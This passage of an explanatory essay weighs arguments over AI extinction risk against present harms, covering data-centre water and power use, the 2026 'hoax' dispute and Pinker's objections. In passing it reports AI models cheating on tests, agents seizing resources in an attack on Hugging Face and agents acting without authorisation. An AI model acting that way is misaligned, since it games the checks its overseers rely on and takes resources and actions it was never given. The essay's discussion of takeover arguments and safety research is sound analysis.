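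Moreno-Gama also faces state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. In April his lawyer, Diamond Ward, told reporters that this was "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In June police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The claims about what he did and why were still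 allegations at that point.

If they are all true, the document would show how he justified the attack, so the fear of extinction had something to do with it. It wouldn't show that he would have stayed at home if he had never heard of the danger, because a person in a psychotic crisis might have fixed on something else. Nor would it show which warning, if any, led him to attack. Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him might have played a part. About two years earlier, Moreno-Gama had joined the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". Ward said that he had publicly argued for peaceful measures.

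One case also can't show how often warnings lead to violence. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and hardly any have attacked anybody. Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and nearly all of them are peaceful. But a warning that reaches 50 million people and pushes one in ten million to violence would still lead to five attackers.

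Abrams has two other examples, but both are weak. The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, bombed people for nearly 20 years because he thought industrial society itself was a disaster, so people can turn to violence against technology without a theory of superintelligence. She links the Zizians, a small group, to six deaths and says their leader came to favour violence as a way to stop AI, but she doesn't say that any of the deaths was part of an attempt to stop it.

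Researchers could test the charge that talk of extinction encourages violence by comparing the number of threats against people who work on AI with the amount of alarming news over time. They could also have people read either a frightening or a sober article, then ask whether violence against AI companies is ever justified. The studies that tested messages about AI measured worry and support for policies, not views on violence.

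Abrams wants companies to be open about the risks but to rely on facts instead of fear. This is good advice for anyone who exaggerates, but it is harder to follow for someone who has thought carefully and believes that everyone will probably die, because an honest account of that belief will sound apocalyptic however calmly he gives it. He can at least be clear about what he is asking people to do. Yudkowsky called for lawful force by governments, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, responded to the attack by saying that violence has no place in the debate.

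### What divides the two camps

All three charges are more persuasive to people who already think a catastrophe very unlikely. If the chance is one in a billion, almost any time spent on it is a distraction, but if it is one in ten, it makes little sense to object to frequent discussion of it. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and early 2026, and traced the underlying disagreement about likelihood to particular steps in those arguments. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content.

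LeCun argues that an AI trying to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will work like a spam filter. This works only if the assistant is on your side, and premise 2 is a reason to doubt that. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. He is asking for a guarantee that we don't demand of any other technology, though he would say that no other technology could kill everyone after one mistake.

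Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute about extinction as "emergence versus design". Many pessimists argue that a superintelligence could end up with goals that have no place for humans. Some optimists reply that people design AI, so it won't have the drives that evolution gave animals. OpenAI didn't design o3 to cheat on tests, yet it has done so, which is some evidence so far against this reply. But cheating on a test is very different from wanting to survive at our expense. The optimists' most common reply is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, which doesn't depend on the argument about design.

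The same method gave different results for present harms. On jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements were about forecasts, mainly whether AI will create new work as earlier machines did. On AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, though there were too few arguments to be sure. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for example, doesn't dispute that a chatbot can make people less lonely, but he doubts that it can replace human contact.

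These comparisons are all between optimists and pessimists about the same risk. The quarrel over distraction is between people who would put different risks first, and it may depend more on values than on forecasts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a complaint that rich countries try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and mentions people in Kenya who were dealing with organised misinformation before chatbots existed. Even if two people agreed that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, one might still want to help the Kenyans first because they need help now, so better forecasts wouldn't settle the argument.

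## Data centres: fears about the resources AI uses now

Some people who have never heard of Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis also object to computers taking up land, water and electricity. They live near the site of a new data centre, a building full of computers that run AI and other online services, and they worry about their water supply and their bills.

Opponents of data centres object to the resources AI uses today. The catastrophe argument includes the separate claim that a future superintelligence might seize resources for its own ends. Public debate often mixes the two, because "AI is using up the planet" could mean either.

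Neither claim supports the other. If engineers invented chips that needed hardly any power or cooling, people living near data centres would have much less to complain about, but premise 3, that more resources help with almost any goal, would be as strong or as weak as before. If data centres used ten times as much water, we would learn something about demand for AI, but not what an AI would do if nobody could stop it.

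The two claims also need different evidence. We can check the neighbours' complaint with electricity meters, water bills and air sensors, but to check the other claim we need to see what AI systems do when they have a chance to get resources that nobody gave them. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of this kind, even if the agents used little electricity.

The two claims are indirectly connected. Companies build data centres partly to train more capable AI, so construction on this scale makes premise 1 a little more plausible. But this effect depends on the amount of computing, so someone who fears superintelligence should be just as worried by a data centre that runs on solar power and is cooled with seawater.

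### A small share of the world's electricity, a large share of Ireland's

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), this is about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, or roughly what Germany generates. Data centres that focus on AI used about 155 TWh, a third of the total. The rest ran services such as email and online banking, though the division between AI-focused and other data centres isn't always clear.

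AI's share of data centres' electricity use is growing quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that all data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while world use rose by 3 per cent. AI-focused centres used 50 per cent more. The central forecast in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* is that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of world electricity demand.

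S&P Global, a financial data company, gives a 2025 total about 60 per cent higher than the IEA's. S&P Global's total includes cryptocurrency mining, which Our World in Data thinks explains up to two-thirds of the gap. Neither S&P Global nor the IEA has explained its method in enough detail to account for the rest.

Data centres strain electricity supplies more in some places than world totals suggest. They use about 5 per cent of the electricity in the United States, but more than 20 per cent in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. According to the IEA, a 100-megawatt AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction will use as much as two million households.

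### Why water depends on the place and the day

Data centres use only about 0.3 per cent of the American public water supply, according to an estimate cited in *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. But a town gets its water from its own reservoir or river, so a low national percentage does little to reassure residents whose local supply is short.

Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, collected figures for 65 facilities around the world. Daily water intake ranged from about 1,000 litres to about 15 million, with a median of about 460,000, nearly seven times the average for a large American office building. About three-quarters of the water was fit to drink, and a typical facility evaporated or otherwise used up 74 per cent of what it took in. Many of the figures came from Google and Microsoft, so little can be concluded from them about small data centres, and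 the office figures date from 2012. The comparison still casts doubt on the industry's claim that most data centres use no more water than a large office building.

These figures leave out the water that power stations use to generate a data centre's electricity. Cooley and Shimabuku found estimates of this and other indirect use ranging from 2.4 to 12 times the amount used on site, counting only water that doesn't return to its source.

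*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) contrasts The Dalles in Oregon, where water hardly limits data centres, with Phoenix in Arizona, where it can limit even one. Worldwide, 43 per cent of data centres are in areas of high water stress. Companies have mostly chosen sites for their power, land and internet connections.

The strain a data centre puts on a water supply depends as much on the day as on the place. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and they need most of it on the hottest days, when everyone else wants more water too. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, found that a data centre's highest daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. Water utilities have to build pipes and treatment works large enough for that peak.

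By one estimate, American data centres could take about 1 per cent of the year's public water supply in 2030. But if they became no more efficient, the new capacity they would need for peak days would be 0.7 to 1.5 times New York City's average daily supply. If they cut their water use per unit of computing by 10 per cent a year, this would fall to 0.2 to 0.6 times the city's supply.

### One message and one household

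Many people want to know whether their own chatbot use does any harm. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) to answer a 100-word message. An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh a day. To add 1 per cent (290 Wh) to that, it would have to send about 480 messages a day, or one every three minutes, day and night.

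The answer depends heavily on the kind of request. The other estimates in this table come from Our World in Data, which collected them from Google, the research group Epoch AI and the IEA.

| Request | Electricity | Requests a day that would add 1% to household use |
|---|---|---|
| Median text question to Google's Gemini | 0.24 Wh | about 1,200 |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | about 480 |
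| Question with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh | about 120 |
| Question with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh | about 7 |
| Task for an AI agent that reasons at length | 50 Wh | about 6 |

The estimates aren't strictly comparable. The 0.6 Wh includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, whereas the 50 Wh covers only the chips that do the work. None of the estimates includes the user's phone or laptop. Still, someone who gives an agent 100 such tasks a day would use about 5,000 Wh, or 17 per cent of a household's daily electricity use. The claim that "AI queries use almost nothing" is therefore true of ordinary chat but not of everything people now do with AI.

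Comparisons with other software can also mislead, because a large multiple of a tiny amount can still be small. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Andy Masley, who blogs about AI and the environment, pointed out that a digital clock uses a million times as much power as an analogue watch. People don't generally worry about the clock, because it still uses very little power.

The best-known estimate of the water AI uses is now too high for an ordinary question. In 2024 the Washington Post, working with the engineer Shaolei Ren and his colleagues, estimated that a 100-word answer from ChatGPT used just over half a litre of water. Other outlets repeated this as settled fact. Ren has since told Sentient, a news site, that it was the best estimate possible at the time. Google's own figure for Gemini is about a quarter of a millilitre. That understates the total because, as *Google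 study directly measures electricity water use and greenhouse emissions* notes, Google left out the water used to generate electricity.

The small amount of electricity used per message doesn't settle whether data centres will strain the grid in a place like Virginia. The IEA estimates that replacing every ordinary internet search in the world with a simple AI answer would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now, so people who give up chatbots to save electricity are giving up one of the smaller uses. Most of the growth in data centres' electricity use must have other sources, and the IEA expects much of it to come from heavier uses such as video and agents.

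### The error in *Empire of AI*

In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao described a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people near Santiago in Chile. She wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's population. Google's filing gave a figure of 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. Hao divided this by about 5.1 million litres, the residents' yearly use according to a government document.

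In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) noticed that this left each resident with less than a fifth of a litre a day for drinking, cooking and washing. He suspected that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres (1,000 litres each).

Masley was right. The government document had used the wrong unit, and the true figure for the residents was about 5.1 billion litres. Undark (2025) reports that Hao acknowledged the mistake in a Twitter thread that November. On 17 December Hao (2025) published a full correction, thanked Masley, and accepted that she should have checked whether the number made sense. The correction reduced the ratio of the data centre's water use to the residents' from 1,045 to 1.045. The new sentence says that the data centre could use more water than the entire population in a year.

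Masley had put the error at a factor of 4,500 because he also objected to the figure of 169 litres. That was the most Google would be allowed to take, and a Google centre in The Dalles with the same limit had used only about 20 per cent of it. Hao kept the maximum, replying that nobody knows what discount to apply to a centre that doesn't exist yet, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought 48 per cent more for three data centres in Spain. The confirmed error is a factor of 1,000, and the rest of Masley's figure depends on a guess about how the centre would have run.

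On its busiest day the centre could have taken 14.6 million litres of water, slightly more than all the residents use on an average day. That maximum is the right figure for judging whether the local water system could have coped, but multiplying it by 365 gives a yearly total that the centre would probably never reach.

In a second correction, Hao changed her claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Her source gave this as the amount withdrawn, most of which power stations return to the river or lake it came from. The amount consumed was about a tenth as much. The new text refers to water "use" and explains that this includes water used to generate electricity.

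Masley still disagreed with parts of the chapter, but he praised Hao for her directness and for making corrections on both of his main points. This correction went much better than most attempts to correct myths about superintelligence, largely because Hao could look up the residents' water use. But she had already repeated the old figure in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

### Complaints that hold up

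Masley also wrote that data centres don't seem to have harmed access to water in America at all. Even if that was true in 2025, local officials have good reasons to worry about the future. In Newton County, Georgia, meeting a new data centre's request for about 23 million litres a day could use up the county's entire surplus. "We just don't have the water," a water authority representative said in an interview quoted by Han and colleagues.

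Botetourt County, Virginia, and its water utility have acknowledged in an agreement that a Google project could limit the water supply for other customers and hold back future development. The county will contribute up to $300 million towards finding new supplies, according to E&E News' *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure*. Google says the water there is clean enough to reuse several times in its cooling system, and county officials expect tax revenue from the data centre to cover the cost.

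A company can avoid using water by cooling its data centres with air, but this takes more electricity. At a new group of data centres in Louisiana, cooling with water is expected to cut demand for electricity by 25 to 35 per cent at the hottest times. Keeping a promise to use no water may therefore put more strain on the grid on hot days, when people also turn on their air conditioning.

Some residents have had to breathe dirtier air. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI quickly installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power a data centre. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods afterwards.

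The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. A new data centre can lower prices if the grid has spare capacity, because its purchases spread the cost of existing power lines and power stations over more sales. It can raise prices if the utility has to build more and other customers pay for it. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in states with many data centres. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the rise. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead.

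More of these disputes are likely to reach the countryside. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which 87 per cent of existing American data centres were in urban areas, but more than two-thirds of planned ones were in rural areas. Many of the new sites may still be fairly close to cities. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) shows that 19 of the 21 large AI centres under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

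### What one paragraph does to opinion

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how the framing of AI's environmental effects changes people's views. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy in buildings, two read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and the fifth read nothing. In each pair, one group's text cited a scientist and the other's cited a news article.

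Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing was slightly optimistic, with an average of 8.5. The positive texts raised the rating by about 21 points and the negative ones lowered it by 29. The negative texts also increased support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, but only by about five points. It made almost no difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist.

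The negative texts also lowered people's expectations on a broader question, AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, while the positive texts barely changed them. Hoes and Gilardi had found that headlines about catastrophe don't make people care less about present harms. The 10.5-point drop suggests that reading about a present harm can make people gloomier about AI in general. But the question didn't mention extinction or loss of control, and readers could have been thinking of climate change, which the first line of the text mentioned.

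The experiment also shows how easily an old number can shape opinion. According to the negative texts, adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 TWh a year, as much electricity as Ireland uses. That figure came from a 2023 estimate, and the IEA's later figure for all internet searches is less than a seventh of it. Brodeur and colleagues measured opinions only once, right after participants read the texts, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted or whether a correction would have reversed them.

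### Do the same people fear both?

In an August 2026 survey by the news outlet Heatmap, 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centre development in their communities, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) discusses an earlier Heatmap poll, in which attitudes were broadly neutral nationwide and water and electricity use were the most persuasive objections. Opinion has probably hardened since then, though some of the difference could come from the wording of the questions.

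Many opponents might accept a data centre on better terms. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, concludes from earlier research that people's acceptance of data centres tends to depend on the local costs and benefits.

Neither Heatmap result shows whether the people who oppose data centres also fear an AI catastrophe. Trump dismissed the fear of catastrophe and promoted data centres in the same post in September 2026, but this is evidence of his politics, not of what opponents of data centres believe. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a likely cause of human extinction also rose over the past year, but the two fears could be growing in different people. Only surveying the same people about both could show how far the fears overlap.

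There are reasons to expect some overlap between people who worry about the resources data centres use and people who fear superintelligence. Someone who distrusts AI companies may believe both warnings. Someone who fears superintelligence also has a reason to oppose large data centres wherever they are, because companies need them to train more capable AI. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the biggest ones for this reason, not because of their water use.

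People who live near a data centre and people who fear superintelligence could campaign together against it and still want different things. If the company recycled its water, paid for its own power lines and stopped using gas turbines, many of the neighbours might be satisfied, but nothing would have changed for those who fear superintelligence. A ban on the largest training runs might reassure them, but the data centre could still use just as much of the neighbours' water to answer questions and make videos.

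## The "hoax" dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 President Donald Trump grouped people who fear superintelligence together with people who object to data centres and accused them all of spreading a hoax. In 2023 President Joe Biden's press secretary had laughed when a reporter read out a warning about AI, but had said the White House was taking the matter seriously. Trump told Americans not to take it seriously, although by then the heads of leading AI companies were giving the warning themselves.

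### From a resignation to an accord

The dispute began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to the British magazine Prospect, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him up. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans as ">10% within the next decade". On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that this figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

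Researchers had resigned over such fears before. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists several, including Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Financial Express (2026) reports that thousands of people at AI companies had also signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to get involved. Nobody really knows why Coxon's posts spread so much further. One of Noahpinion's guesses is that AI had become good enough to worry people outside the industry.

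On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and he proposed a three-step plan to do it. He said he had grown more worried because of incidents that year in which AI agents acted without authorisation, and because AI might soon improve itself without human help. According to Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with him within a couple of hours.

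The next day, in Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force (Stan, 2026, *‘I am the Hoax Buster’*). On Monday 14 September he published a string of posts on Truth Social, his social network, and wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax".

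On 29 September, Trump met Amodei, Musk and other technology executives at the White House. The Associated Press reported that he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A reporter then began a question by reminding Trump that he had called AI a hoax, and staff hurried the press out of the room. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Handlers Cut Event*, treats this as an escape from an awkward question but admits that the event was already winding down.

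The accord is hard to reconcile with the posts, because a hoax wouldn't require an auditor. But companies could use the same controls against ordinary dangers such as hacking, so signing it didn't commit Trump to believing in an AI catastrophe. His government was also divided. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, links to reports of a split among his top aides over AI policy and of a federal investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers.

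Later in the year Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang was apparently reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who believed he had used the company's chatbot to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Minsky's story. The claim was still unverified.

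### Trump's version and the researchers' version

Trump described the hoax most fully in a post printed by Hindustan Times. He defined it as the belief that "AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into American cities. The table compares his definition with what Coxon and Hubinger had written.

| Trump's version | The researchers' words | What changed |
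|---|---|---|
| AI "is going to" destroy the world | Coxon: it "could" kill us all by the end of the decade. Hubinger: more than 10 per cent within ten years | A risk became a certainty |
| AI will "consume" the world | AI could kill all humans | A warning about people became one about the planet |
| Robots will march into cities | Companies are racing towards a self-improving superintelligence | A computer program became an army |
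| Robots will get rid of "us all" | AI "could kill all humans" | Little, apart from the robots and the missing "could" |
| The warning is a hoax | The people building AI "earnestly believe" it | A sincere belief became a lie |

Trump's account had some basis. Yudkowsky thinks that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, and people who discuss such scenarios do write about AIs that eat sunlight. But Coxon and Hubinger said neither of these things in the remarks that caused the uproar. Trump combined the most extreme form of the warning with the plot of a film and didn't say which premise of the catastrophe argument he rejected.

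Calling something a hoax means accusing somebody of lying, not just of being wrong. As evidence, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His vice president, JD Vance, also said he felt a "bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them. The suspicion is reasonable, but Trump's question is better evidence that the executives are sincere than that they are lying, because if the rules really would bankrupt the companies, as he suggested, asking for them would be a very strange way to make money.

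He also suggested that the people behind the warnings were working for others who didn't have America's interests at heart, and told Huang that these might include China. According to Stan, Trump also claimed that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but didn't say where Xi had announced this. China did reject Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to an article that Shapira links to. China's refusal is a serious objection to America slowing down alone, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

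### How the question became a test of loyalty

Trump wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world, and that data centres are bad for your neighbourhood, had recently said much the same about climate change. This misdescribes them. Amodei, Altman and Musk have warned about AI, but they run companies that depend on data centres, and neighbours have complained about Musk's own in Memphis. Climate scientists didn't generally predict the end of the world, and the warming they did predict has happened.

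The comparison was more effective as politics. Few voters can judge for themselves whether training will give a superintelligence the goals its makers intended, so many will rely on people they trust. A voter who already believes that climate change is a hoax can dismiss the warning about AI in the same way, without considering any of the four premises. A Republican politician who took the warning seriously would have to contradict the president, and might also seem to be siding with environmentalists. By Trump's account, even people who had complained only about their electricity bills belonged to a movement of "Revolutionaries" for an evil cause.

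Trump put AI warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, calls this the "partisan grammar" that has defined Trump's movement for a decade. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", a psychological operation, tied to the coming elections.

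Democrats were also taking sides. Noahpinion reports that Barack Obama was urging his party to focus on AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone who worked on it. The bill gave voters who disliked Sanders another reason to dislike the warning.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, rejected a pause without dismissing the danger or calling anybody a liar. He called Coxon's words "scary as hell" but thought a pause was impossible because China wouldn't join it. He said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. His talk of robots is as misleading as Trump's, and an American superintelligence with the wrong goals would be no safer than a Chinese one.

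Voters divided less sharply than politicians did. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, so some of them answered before Trump's posts. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 vote. Among both Republican and Democratic voters, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 61 per cent of Republican voters and 72 per cent of Democratic ones. Support for a pause differed slightly more, at 44 per cent of Republican voters and 58 per cent of Democratic ones.

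A few days later YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News and found that views of AI didn't closely follow party lines. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own. Very few wanted to stop its development completely, but many wanted to slow it down, even though most thought America had to move faster than China.

Over a longer period, however, the two sides have moved apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, so a president's mockery can't be the main explanation for it.

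### Attacks on the believers

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called the fear of extinction a "doomsday cult". In an interview that Fox News publicised on 16 September, he blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and said it dominated the culture of AI companies. He thought its members were obsessed with creating a "machine god", whereas other people wanted to use AI to create jobs and prosperity. Townhall (2026), a conservative website, quotes him at length and agrees.

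Sankar's main evidence was that the prophecies began in the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing". He is roughly right about when Yudkowsky and Bostrom started writing about extinction, but researchers had been working on AI since the 1950s, and Turing gave his warning in 1951. Giving a warning early also doesn't make it a bad warning.

Sankar's claim that the predictions have "no rooting in a technical reality" is the part of his case that could damage the catastrophe argument. A technical obstacle to superintelligence would count against premise 1, but he names none in the remarks Townhall quotes. His complaint about a cult concerns the people who hold the belief and doesn't show that the belief is false.

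The objection does have some force against Coxon's version of the warning, which asked readers to take the danger seriously largely because the people building AI believed in it. If those people all learned the idea from the same movement, a hundred of them agreeing may be little better evidence than one. That is a reason to judge the warning by its argument rather than by how many people believe it. The objection applies less to Hinton, who made his name in AI research long before effective altruism existed.

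The essay in Prospect makes a more careful version of the same point. According to the essay, journalists barely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed the people making the technology must know best. Emily Bender, a linguist, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, the media believe people in the industry whether they are promoting AI or warning about it, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

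Bender is right that building a system doesn't make someone an expert on everything it might do. An engineer may know how to train a model but have no idea how hard it is to make a virus or disable an electricity grid. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has raised the same problem. The article agrees that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect it to happen, which is a reason to doubt their confidence in premise 4. Marcus also thought Coxon was exaggerating how soon the danger would come, but he found the account of the two companies plausible and disturbing.

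Prospect's essay also attacks premise 1. It argues that companies define artificial general intelligence by picking whichever human abilities are achievable and useful to sell, such as mathematics, and leaving out others, such as empathy. That definition is an arbitrary description of the human mind, but an AI wouldn't need empathy to overpower us and might be more dangerous without it. The essay's other complaint is the familiar one that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

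Some of the ridicule came from people who dislike both Trump and the AI industry. Defector, a website that began as a sports blog, told readers that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity" and that Claude wouldn't tell their refrigerators to eat them. Coxon was worried about a future superintelligence, so the joke works only if future AI is much like autocorrect. Defector also claimed that the alarmists in the industry overwhelmingly want people to accept AI as inevitable, not to slow it down. The July letter and Amodei's essay are evidence against this, although the companies kept building AI after both.

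The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan agreed with the industry about AI's abilities but still dismissed the danger. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said extinction by AI was on a par with the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow, and that people feared it mainly because of films (Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*). Mounk noted that Kaplan had at times argued that AI may already have reached general intelligence, so Kaplan can't rely on the usual argument that the danger is remote because nobody knows how to build such a machine. Films may well explain where many people got their fear, but that doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

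### Pinker's objections and Alexander's replies

Steven Pinker came closer than most of the others to attacking the premises. Some of his social media posts frustrated Scott Alexander, who challenged him to a public debate in September. Pinker declined and explained his views in an open letter in the magazine Quillette. He regards such debates as a spectator sport, according to a Chinese report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

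Pinker argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising, from animals to humans to AI, until it becomes perfect knowledge. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, premise 1 is doubtful, because perhaps no machine will be better than us at nearly everything. Premise 4 would be weaker too, because an AI couldn't invent a decisive weapon just by thinking.

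Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that if models keep improving in that sense, they will eventually exceed humans. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans, because size isn't a single quantity. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any substance. Yet anyone can see that a cruise ship is bigger than a person without having a theory of size.

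He also had evidence that AI's abilities tend to rise together. The models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. Alexander cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on a test. Psychologists have found a similar factor in people, where it is the basis of IQ, and in rats.

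Pinker had answered this point some years earlier. He accepts that IQ measures real differences between people, but thinks it has no bearing on AI. In a passage Hanania quotes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, he compares IQ to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but this doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody can design a "superathlete" by imagining a higher score.

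The comparison is good, but it doesn't fully support Pinker's argument. If every athlete's times improved each year in all five events, we could expect next year's champion to be better without knowing how muscles work. But we couldn't tell from the scores where the improvement would stop. Alexander accepts that AI's progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a convincing reason why this should happen just below the human level. Pinker should give one, because human abilities aren't an obvious limit for a machine.

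Pinker has also been wrong about AI before. In 2022 the leading models couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems, and Pinker doubted it. Alexander was right, and Pinker now admits that he underestimated language models. That should make us trust his forecasts less, though it doesn't refute his argument about the limits of intelligence.

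Better test scores don't refute Pinker's point about experiments. An AI could read everything ever written about viruses and still need a laboratory to find out which of its ideas worked. The experiments would take time, and people might notice them. This is probably his strongest argument, though the need for experiments wouldn't do much to stop an AI that could pay people to run them without telling them why.

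His argument is weaker when he says that scenarios such as the paperclip maximizer confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In an earlier debate with Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* complained that he didn't seem to know about instrumental convergence. They were right, because premise 3 doesn't require a machine to have any such lust. Thorstad's objection to that premise avoids this mistake.

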